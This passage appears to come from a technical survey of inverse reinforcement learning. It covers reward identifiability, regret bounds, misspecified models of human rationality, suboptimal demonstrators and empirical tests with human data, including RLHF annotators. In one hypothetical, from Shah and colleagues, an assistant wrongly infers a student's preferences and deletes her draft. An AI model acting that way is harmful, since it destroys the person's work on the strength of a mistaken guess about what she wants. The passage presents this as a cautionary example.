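One remedy is to watch people with the same reward in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators with different dynamics or discount factors, provided their situations differ enough. A second courier with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the left gate at 5 under the arrival reward and still at 9 under the gate reward. With α = 3, she would go left on 84% of trips under the arrival reward and 95% under the gate reward. To use this difference, the learner has to know both discount factors and be right that the two couriers want the same thing.

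For two sets of dynamics and a common discount factor, the condition is a rank test on the transition probabilities, which an engineer can run in advance. But the test gives only a yes or no, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a yes can be almost worthless with finite data. In their example, each building has two rooms, A and B, and the demonstrator earns 1 point for each step in room B. Her actions have no effect on where she goes in the first building and a very slight effect in the second. The pair passes the test, yet the reversed reward, which penalises room B, fits her behaviour exactly in the first building and almost exactly in the second. In a third building, room A always leads to B, and from B she can stay or leave. A planner with the reversed reward leaves B at every opportunity. With a discount factor of 0.9 and each room equally likely as the starting point, it collects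 5.0 of a possible 9.5 points.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how different the two environments are in the respects that matter for identification. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. The guarantee is real but very weak, because C can be tiny. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and a largest reward equal to the entropy weight, just two of the factors in 1/C multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε̂², so a loss of at most 0.1 would need more than 10³³ demonstrations from each person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst-case bound that later work may improve. In their grid simulations, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations, rewards did transfer better when the two training environments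 differed more.

Another remedy is to restrict the rewards that the learner considers, for example to those that depend only on the place, which rules out the gate reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such a reward is identifiable up to a constant. The restriction is partly testable, since many policies are inconsistent with every reward of this kind. But a policy can pass the test by coincidence. If the courier goes left because the right gate sticks, a place-only reward will give the door a value that it doesn't have for the courier.

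Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provide another rank test for rewards built from known features. The features pass if no combination of them can reproduce shaping or the cost in a known constraint. If they pass and the true reward is one of their combinations, unlimited data identify it exactly. In the yard, shaping takes up 15 of the 60 dimensions and a lawn constraint takes up one more, so at most 44 independent features can pass. A feature that counts steps onto the lawn fails if the constraint counts the same steps, because the learner can't separate a dislike of the lawn from a rule against it.

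If the designers can easily alter the environment, they can choose where to ask for demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Their algorithm then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator is optimal with a known entropy weight.

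Under these assumptions, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For any other environment, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the available environments do not reduce this term.

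In simulations with 100 mazes, a version of the algorithm without the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach, which a trip to the goal wouldn't show.

When no further data or restrictions are available, the designers have to choose among the rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* sorts the options into best-case, worst-case and average-case methods. A best-case method picks any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. After the builders' changes, a robot using this method with the two gate-problem rewards would lose either nothing or 9 points. Under a worst-case method,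 the robot would choose a gate by tossing a coin, which limits the expected loss to 4.5 points under either reward.

An average-case method minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit. Because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. If the arrival and gate rewards have equal weight, both gates are worth 4.5 after the change, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, which fairly reflects the evidence.

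The weights matter because an even spread over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. The paper derives weights that remove this bias and an efficient way to estimate the resulting centroid from demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also chooses one representative, a least-squares solution, and proves finite-sample guarantees for it. Both guarantees concern how accurately the learner estimates the chosen representative, but the demonstrator's own reward may be a different member of the family.

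### From a small reward error to a large loss

Even if the designers get close to the true reward, whether this prevents harm depends on how they measure closeness. Skalse and Abate note that ordinary numerical distance can be misleading. A reward scaled down almost to zero is very close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a learned reward can have a small expected error on the training distribution and still lead to high regret when a planner optimises it, meaning that the resulting policy earns much less true reward than the best one.

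A short construction shows when this can happen. Let D(s,a) be the share of the training data in which the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Suppose there is a bad policy, and the states and actions it uses make up at most a share ε of the data. Change the true reward only on those states and actions, by raising it to the highest value that the true reward takes anywhere. No change exceeds the full range of the reward, so

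Σ D(s,a) |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| ≤ ε × (range of R).

The bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward R̂. The average error is small because the data rarely include the places where R̂ is wrong, but the planner then chooses a policy that goes only to those places.

Suppose a courier at the original gates goes left on 99 trips in 100. The true worth of the left gate is 9 points and of the right gate 0, but a learned reward gives them 9 and 10. The learned reward's average error on the courier's trips is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points. A robot that maximises this reward goes right every time, so it earns 9 points less per trip than it would by going left, and the average error on its trips is 10 points.

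A small enough average error would rule this out. The right gate can look as good as the left only if the errors on the two gates add up to at least 9 points. The average is lowest when all 9 points are on the right gate, where they add only 0.09 to it. Any average error below 0.09 therefore guarantees that the robot goes left. If the courier went right on one trip in 10,000, the threshold would be 0.0009. If she never went right, even an average error of zero would not guarantee that the robot goes left.

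Large problems make this worse. Suppose a task offers 1,000 options, of which 900 are bad. However the designers collect their data, at least one bad option makes up no more than 1/900 of it. The learned reward can overrate that option enough for a planner to pick it and still have an average error of only about 0.1% of the reward's range. To rule this out, the designers must either bound the error for every state and action the planner could use or limit where the planner may go.

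### The same setting and a new one

Guaranteeing that a robot will match the demonstrator in the setting where it learned is much easier, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a sample bound for this task that also covers constrained problems. For the yard, with a separate feature for each of the 60 combinations of square and action, about 25,000 recorded trips of 42 moves each are enough for the robot to come within 0.1 of the courier's performance with 95% confidence, on a scale where rewards lie between −1 and 1. The figure for arbitrary new dynamics was above 10³³. Both figures are upper bounds, and the real requirements may be far lower. However, collecting more trips in one unchanged yard would not remove the ambiguity that makes guarantees for new dynamics hard.

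Experiments show the same difference. Villin and colleagues found that copying actions and learning a reward worked about equally well when all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward. They then trained on diverse environments and tested each method on 1,000 unseen ones. With a uniformly diverse training set and 100 demonstrations, their active method had a worst-case loss of 0.03. A reward learned in a single environment had a loss of 0.18, worse than the 0.15 from copying the demonstrator's actions. Designers often choose IRL over copying because they expect a reward to carry over to new conditions. In this test, the learned reward did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

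## What can be proved when the demonstrator is not optimal

The guarantees discussed so far assume that the demonstrator is optimal, or noisy in exactly the way the learner's model describes. People have habits, misjudge how long things take and give in to temptation. Theorists have worked out how badly such departures from the model can mislead a learner, and what the learner can still recover if someone quantifies them.

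### One habit in the yard

In a proof, the optimality assumption turns each observed choice into an inequality. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s, then

Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,a′) for every other action a′.

Q depends on the reward, so each inequality rules out some rewards. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality. In the yard example, the courier's detour rules out every lawn penalty g below 1.39.

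Suppose the courier doesn't mind the grass, so g is 0. She walks round it out of habit, because there was a pit there last summer. The inequality now excludes the true reward, and observing ten thousand more trips would only give the same inequality. A robot that learns from her will take the detour too, and will lose 1.25 points a trip under her true reward.

Suppose she forgets her habit once and crosses the lawn. If we still assume she acts optimally, crossing must be at least as good as the detour, so g can be at most 1.39. The two inequalities together give g = 1.39 exactly. This value is the penalty at which the two routes tie. It depends on the shape of the yard, so it isn't a precise measurement of her tastes.

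Modelling the demonstrator as noisy does not correct for a habit. Suppose that on reaching the square west of the lawn she crosses on 1 visit in 100 and otherwise steps round it, equally often to the north and to the south. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality with β = 5 infers from these frequencies that g is about 2.2, while one that assumes β = 1 infers about 5.3. A habit biases the estimate in the same direction on every trip, so it does not average out over many trips as random slips do.

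*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random noise can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the learner attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate rewards, it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

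### Preferences and irrationality can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the obvious remedy, learning the demonstrator's biases along with the reward, is impossible from behaviour alone. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the "planner" p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, biases included. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

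For any reward at all, some planner makes the pair compatible, namely the one that outputs π whatever reward it receives. An observer who knew exactly what the courier would do in every situation could therefore not rule out a single reward. All of these explanations fit her trips:

- She dislikes the lawn and plans perfectly.
- She doesn't mind the lawn but has a habit of avoiding it.
- She wants nothing, and simply makes these moves.
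- She gets a point for each of her usual moves and never thinks beyond the next one.
- She loves trampling grass and delivering late, and always picks the plan that gives her least of what she wants.

Watching a demonstrator of known rationality in several environments can narrow down the reward. More environments may not help here, because each of these explanations can also fit the demonstrator's behavior in other yards.

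A robot that cannot rule out any reward cannot guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward R with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

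Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth explanations above consist of the policy plus a line or two of code, so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. The fifth puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward of the first, so it is about as simple. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

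Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, but they label this a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible account has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one referee objected that the submitted version had assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, and that the result relied on a constant that could be large. The referee found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convincing, but the constant remains a weakness. It depends on the programming language, and they concede that in a contrived language the sensible pair would be the shortest.

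None of this matters for copying the demonstrator, since all the pairs predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, compares the problem with physics, where two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But a robot that is trying to help a person would act differently under two accounts of that person's preferences, even if both predict the same actions by the person.

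### What knowledge from outside the data can add

The usual reply is that nobody has to start from behaviour alone. We know that couriers generally want parcels to arrive, and that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This knowledge is well supported and comes from talking to people, paying them and being people ourselves. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They call such premises normative assumptions and point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, which requires them to share some of these assumptions.

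If people are broadly competent at pursuing their goals, as the reply assumes, we can rule out extreme explanations, such as the courier who always works against herself. But this does not help much with the habit, because a courier who dislikes grass and a courier with an old habit are both broadly competent. To tell them apart, the learner would need to know how strong this courier's habits are at this spot.

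Even a perfectly competent demonstrator's behavior may not be enough to identify the reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which reward she has, but only to an observer who already makes assumptions about how people behave.

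Shah and colleagues tested the reply experimentally in 2019. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks. A neural network learned to reproduce the planning of simulated demonstrators with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, and the learner then used the network to infer rewards from behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when some rewards were known. The planning networks of the time limited the results, and Shah and colleagues expected better ones to improve them, although the method would still need both assumptions.

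### How wrong a model can be

Skalse and Abate ask the narrower question of how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner assumes a behavioural model f but the demonstrator's behaviour comes from another model g. Some mismatch between f and g is certain, because no one has a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour. Such an account, they observe, would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

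They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The reward that the learner infers is therefore close to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The learner would therefore also come close if its model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model says is impossible.
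4. f and g are different.

The distance between rewards is STARC, the same 0-to-1 measure that they apply to changed environments. To remove differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, STARC considers every version of the reward that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can produce, takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and rescales it to length 1. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two rescaled rewards. It reaches 1 only if the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The regret from optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

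The optimality model fails the second condition when ε is small. The expert who always eats the muffin could have a reward of 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for cake and −1 for soup, or the same reward with cake and soup swapped. For a single repeated choice, removing the irrelevant differences means subtracting the average, and the distance between the two rewards is then 0.86. So even a learner with the correct model could be off by 0.86, and the model is not ε-robust for any smaller ε, whatever the alternative g. Such a threshold always exists, except in trivial problems with one state and two actions.

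The Boltzmann model does better when its parameter β is wrong. Its action probabilities depend on β × Q, so a learner that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 5 infers a reward five times too large. Scaling a reward by a positive constant does not change how it ranks policies, so the distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0. The same is true of a wrong entropy weight α in the maximum causal entropy model.

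This tolerance disappears if the designers fix part of the reward. In the yard, the penalty for a move is fixed at 1, so the learner can't rescale the whole reward. Suppose the courier has g = 3 and β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers g = 9.5 from how rarely she steps onto the lawn instead of going round it. In the fenced yard, where the only way to the door is across the grass, the courier would cross and lose 6.1 points. Under the inferred reward, the robot would lose 12 points by crossing and only 10 by pacing about for ever, so it would stay at the depot.

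An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), covers the case where designers only need the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. It proves that the Boltzmann model is adequate for this exactly when the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The demonstrator's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The courier with the old habit does not meet this condition, because her most frequent action is not her best one.

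### Small errors in the observed policy

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, predicting behaviour almost perfectly does not guarantee an almost correct inferred reward. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. For any ε below 1, however strict the limit on how far the demonstrator's policy departs from the model's prediction, there are true rewards for which the inferred reward is more than ε away.

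The proof relies on weak preferences. Someone with β = 1 who values a muffin at 0.02 points more than cake picks the muffin 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but the behaviour they produce differs by only one percentage point. Finite samples can cause shifts of this size too. Even without bias, a learner would need about 27,000 observed choices to identify the preferred option 95% of the time, and more if the preference were weaker.

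Excluding small rewards does not remove the problem. If the muffin is worth 100.01 and the cake 99.99, both rewards are large, but the choice still depends on a difference of 0.02. Skalse and Abate show that the theorem holds as long as the learner's class contains every reward of some fixed length.

The result is a worst case, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. One bad pair of rewards makes a model fail their definition, even if the model works for most others. They suggest that a narrower class of rewards or a less strict distance measure might allow positive results, provided the narrower class still contains the true reward. For example, if the designers know that the person prefers one snack to the other by at least 2 points and that β is 1, the person will choose the favourite at least 88% of the time. The observed frequency would have to be off by 76 percentage points to reverse the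 inference. Joey Hong and colleagues proved a more favourable, linear bound in 2022, using ordinary numerical distance and assuming that a single reward fits the data best.

The strong distance also makes some harmless errors look serious. A person who prefers muffins by 0.02 points loses only 0.02 points when the robot brings cake, but STARC ignores the size of a reward and counts this as the largest possible error. But a person with a 2-point preference and β = 0.01 would make exactly the same choices and lose a hundred times as much. The learner cannot tell from the choices whether the person has a weak preference or has a strong one and chooses badly. In a safety argument, then, a close fit to behaviour is weak evidence about the reward wherever the behaviour is close to random. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate prove related results for a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly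 wrong dynamics.

### Putting a number on suboptimality

A learner could assume a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, instead of modeling those mistakes in detail. This keeps the inequalities that follow from assuming optimality but loosens them.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add less skilled demonstrators to an optimal one. Each comes with a known number ξ, the most by which their expected total reward can fall short of the expert's from any starting state. A reward is feasible only if it makes the expert optimal and also satisfies

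V_expert(s) ≤ V_other(s) + ξ in every state s.

The expert's detour shows that the lawn penalty, g, is at least 1.39, but gives no upper limit. Now suppose a trainee always crosses the lawn, and a manager certifies that this is at most 2 points worse than the best route from any square. From the square west of the lawn, crossing is worse than the detour by g − 1.39, so g can be at most 3.39. This bound is enough to show that the robot should cross in the fenced yard, where crossing loses at most 6.5 points and pacing about loses 10.

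The trainee is useful because he behaves differently from the expert and still does nearly as well. A trainee who copied the expert would add no information, and neither would one with a very large ξ. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set with these extra demonstrators takes at least as much data as learning it with the expert alone. When ξ is small, their lower bound includes a term that grows as the less skilled demonstrators' actions become rarer.

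All of this still requires one demonstrator who is actually optimal. If the designers treat the courier with the old habit as that demonstrator, the lower limit of 1.39 remains false no matter how many trainees they add.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove this requirement. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ, and a reward R stays in the set if

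(best possible return under R) − (demonstrator k's return under R) ≤ εₖ for every k.

Setting εₖ to 0 restores the optimality assumption. Kim and colleagues instead assume that the declared bounds never exclude any of the rewards they want to recover, including the true one. Each new demonstrator can then only shrink the set of candidate rewards, and the true reward stays in it.

They prove two limits on how wrong the remaining rewards can be. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to optimal behaviour and their declared bounds are small. The second does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, so it could apply to a group in which each person is good at a different part of the job. It requires that every reward that is wrong by more than δ is contradicted by the behaviour of some demonstrator whose declared bound is within δ of their actual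 shortfall, measured under a reward that makes the truly optimal behaviour optimal. The declared bound needs to be accurate because one that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high may not exclude any false ones.

The habitual courier's true g is 0, and the detour falls short of the best route by 1.25 points. If the designers declare a bound of 1.25 on this shortfall, every penalty from 0 upwards remains possible. If they declare 0.5, the set starts at g = 0.83 and excludes the true value. Adding the trainee who crosses the lawn, with a bound of 0.5, limits g to at most 1.94. With correct bounds for both people, the robot can therefore narrow g only to between 0 and 1.94. That range doesn't settle which route is better in the open yard, but in the fenced yard crossing is better for every g within it.

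The method worked well in simulations. Kim and colleagues built 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often. In a second test, with a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32% across tests with one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. The demonstrators in both tests were artificial, so the results don't show that anyone could set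 such bounds for people.

### Who could supply the bounds

The new assumption is weaker than optimality, since everyone satisfies it if the bound is large enough. On Kim and colleagues' scale, a bound of 1 always holds but rules out nothing. A useful bound has to be smaller, but it limits how much of the true reward a person loses, and the designers are still trying to find out what the true reward is.

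Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest treating them as settings to tune, starting with generous values and lowering them while checking performance and whether the constraints can still be met. This may produce a good robot, but it gives up the guarantee. In the yard, the designers could lower both bounds to 0 and g = 1.39 would still satisfy every constraint, because the two routes tie at that value. Checking the constraints would therefore not reveal that the true value is 0. A performance check would reveal the error only if it measured what the courier wants in some other way.

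Outcome records are one possible source. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team whose drivers range from professionals to beginners. Such a team could compare lap times, but if lap time were all that mattered, the team would already know the reward. If drivers also care about tyre wear or avoiding crashes, lap times bound only part of the shortfall.

A bound could also come from a test with a known reward, much as Shah and colleagues assumed. The designers could pay the courier by speed in a practice yard and measure how far she falls short of the fastest route. The bound would have a known sampling error, but it would hold only for the practice yard. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and a practice yard without a lawn would not reveal a habit of walking round one. Telling the courier that the pit has gone might reveal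 it. If she then starts to cross the lawn, the detour was a habit, and the designers can measure how much worse it made her route. If she keeps walking round, she may dislike the grass or just have a strong habit, and the designers still have no bound.

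## How much real human behaviour departs from the assumed models

Much of the experimental work on inverse learning contains no people. Researchers usually take a simulated task with a known reward, train an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, and use the agent as the "expert". The expert therefore satisfies the optimality assumption, or nearly does, by construction. If the training algorithm adds an entropy bonus to the reward, as the popular soft actor-critic does, the expert also approximates the maximum causal entropy model. A good score on this benchmark shows that a learner can work with limited data and imperfect computation. It provides almost no evidence that the behavioural model describes people, because the researchers used that model to generate the data.

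### Replacing trained agents with people

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether conclusions drawn from trained agents' demonstrations also hold for human demonstrations. In adversarial imitation, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for resembling the demonstrator. The team trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. Trained agents provided the demonstrations for eight tasks, which included opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. The remaining two tasks repeated the door and hammer tasks with human demonstrations.

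The best design choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or people. The reward formula from adversarial IRL worked best with trained agents. An older formula, −ln(1 − D), worked better with people, where D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Orsini and colleagues suspect the reason is that the first formula in effect sets an infinite penalty on visiting any state the demonstrator never visits, while the second implies a limited penalty. Smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting also worked better with human demonstrations. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped with trained agents but hurt with people.

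Part of the explanation is that people pause to think, so in some states the most common recorded action is to do nothing, and a Boltzmann learner would infer that they prefer doing nothing. People also decided when they had finished, whereas the learner's attempts always lasted 200 steps. Some people may have stopped just before the door was fully open, and the official reward is highest when it is fully open. The results show that a ranking of methods based on trained experts may not hold for human ones, though the team acknowledges that two tasks are too few for a general rule.

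### Robot operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the standard robotics comparison of demonstrators, collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator and 300 from six operators of varying skill. Robots trained on the larger, mixed-skill set succeeded less often, according to the summary in the video dataset paper *HubEgo-100K* (2026).

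Operators differ in both style and skill, and these differences may not harm robot learning equally. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) separates the two in a toy task where scripted operators carry an object past a wall. With 270 demonstrations, replacing one operator with six of mixed skill lowered the robot's success rate by 38 to 49 percentage points. Having operators pass the wall on opposite sides made little difference to the advantage of the method under test (9.0 points against 11.3), because the robot's position shows which route it is on. The operators were programs, so the effects may differ in size for people.

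Skill also depends on the equipment. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a robot hand while looking at one of three drawings of it. On the same task, those who saw a drawing that emphasised only the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 of 600 for those who saw the hand's real shape. A learner that estimates a rationality parameter β from one group would have the wrong value for the other. If it held β fixed, it could attribute the drawing's effect to a difference in what the operators wanted.

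### Pedestrians and drivers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the planning assumption. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people add up reward over the whole future and choose noisily on that basis. The paper's alternative model assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation.

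The table shows how well each method predicted people's choices among five actions in episodes it was not trained on. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the method assigned to the action the person took, so lower is better. Behavioural cloning predicts actions without inferring a reward, and its score gives a rough idea of how predictable people are.

| Method | Crossing: correct | Crossing: log loss | Overtaking: correct | Overtaking: log loss |
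|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| Adversarial imitation without a learned reward | 46.0% | 14.22 | 61.1% | 5.76 |
| IRL with one fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| IRL with a depth that varies by situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Uniform guessing | 20% | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 |

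Standard IRL often predicts the right action, but its log loss is far worse than uniform guessing because it assigns almost no probability to many actions people take. The planning assumption is probably not the only cause, since adversarial imitation without a learned reward does about as badly. Letting the planning depth vary closes 70% of the accuracy gap between standard IRL and behavioural cloning for pedestrians, and 54% for drivers.

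The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards from the standard and limited-foresight models had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method with different random starting points agreed only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a wrong model, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared the rewards only in states that the participants visited, and two methods with the same data and similar training could share an error.

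### Judgements and preferences

Many systems now learn from people's judgements instead of their actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, fits a reward to people's choices between outputs. It usually assumes Boltzmann choice with a fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

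The shape of the noise can be close to the Gumbel distribution that Boltzmann choice requires. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compares this distribution with human ratings of the emotional tone of words and the attractiveness of images. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions was 9.5 percentage points for words and 3 for images. The Gumbel distribution was a practical approximation for 60–80% of the data but fit worse in the extreme tails, and inverse learning can depend heavily on the tails. In the courier's yard, a learner infers the lawn penalty from how rarely the courier steps on the grass, and only the tail distinguishes one visit in 1,000 from one in 6,400.

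People may also have different rewards even when a noise model fits their choices well. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, seven people compared pairs of videos. On average, two annotators agreed on 66.9% of 750 pairs. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7%. If everyone had the same reward and the same β, two people would agree as often as one person does with themselves. The difference suggests that the annotators wanted different things, but the evidence is weak because only one person repeated the task, and that person may have been unusually consistent or have remembered some answers.

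*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent annotators err systematically, so their errors don't cancel out as more annotators join. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

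How well a model fits also depends on how researchers ask people for their preferences. Most methods that learn from preferences between short clips of behaviour assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. An alternative assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible decisions. In 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that the regret model describes people better and that the choice of model affects the reward learned. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) then tried to make people's preferences fit the models. They taught volunteers the scoring rules of a delivery game and randomly assigned them to a control group or to training in one of the two ways of judging clips. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50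 pairs of clips.

Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly closer to the model they had been taught, but only the regret group's choices led more often to a reward that produced near-optimal play. The group trained to compare collected reward fitted its model better than the controls did, yet the rewards learned from its choices were still comparatively poor, so a better fit need not mean a better reward. When the volunteers moved to a different game, the regret training no longer had a significant effect, perhaps because it was tiring to apply. A measured fit therefore applies to a particular group, question and task.

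It is also not always clear which model people depart from. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examines whether people in choice experiments are noisy maximisers or exact followers of a simpler rule, such as drawing up a shortlist and choosing from it. In one experiment, a shortlisting rule fitted 93 of 167 people almost perfectly. Noisy maximisation also fitted some people approximately, and most of those fits passed the same check against random behaviour that was applied to the shortlisting rule. According to the paper, a general answer is unlikely.

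### What a wrong model costs in simulation

None of these studies compares an inferred reward with what people truly want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that this is difficult because an experimenter who asks people for their rewards must already assume something about how their answers relate to what they want. They instead used simulated people, whose true reward they knew. They altered the formula for optimal planning to create biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and varied the strength of each. The main tests used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

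If the learner knew the bias, irrational behaviour often revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. With 30 recorded steps, this was true, at some strength, of every bias except one modelled on loss aversion. A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever of four speed preferences they had, so their behaviour revealed nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they liked speed enough. This gave the learner about one bit of information, enough to narrow four equally likely preferences to two.

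Wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour did much more damage than any difference between the biases themselves. In some cases, the learner ended up giving the true reward less probability than it had before seeing any data. For example, if a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby prize because they never consider a large distant one, a Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby prize must be worth almost as much as the distant one. A roughly correct model removed much of the harm. Learners often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption even if they assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

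### A bound on the reward error, and its conditions

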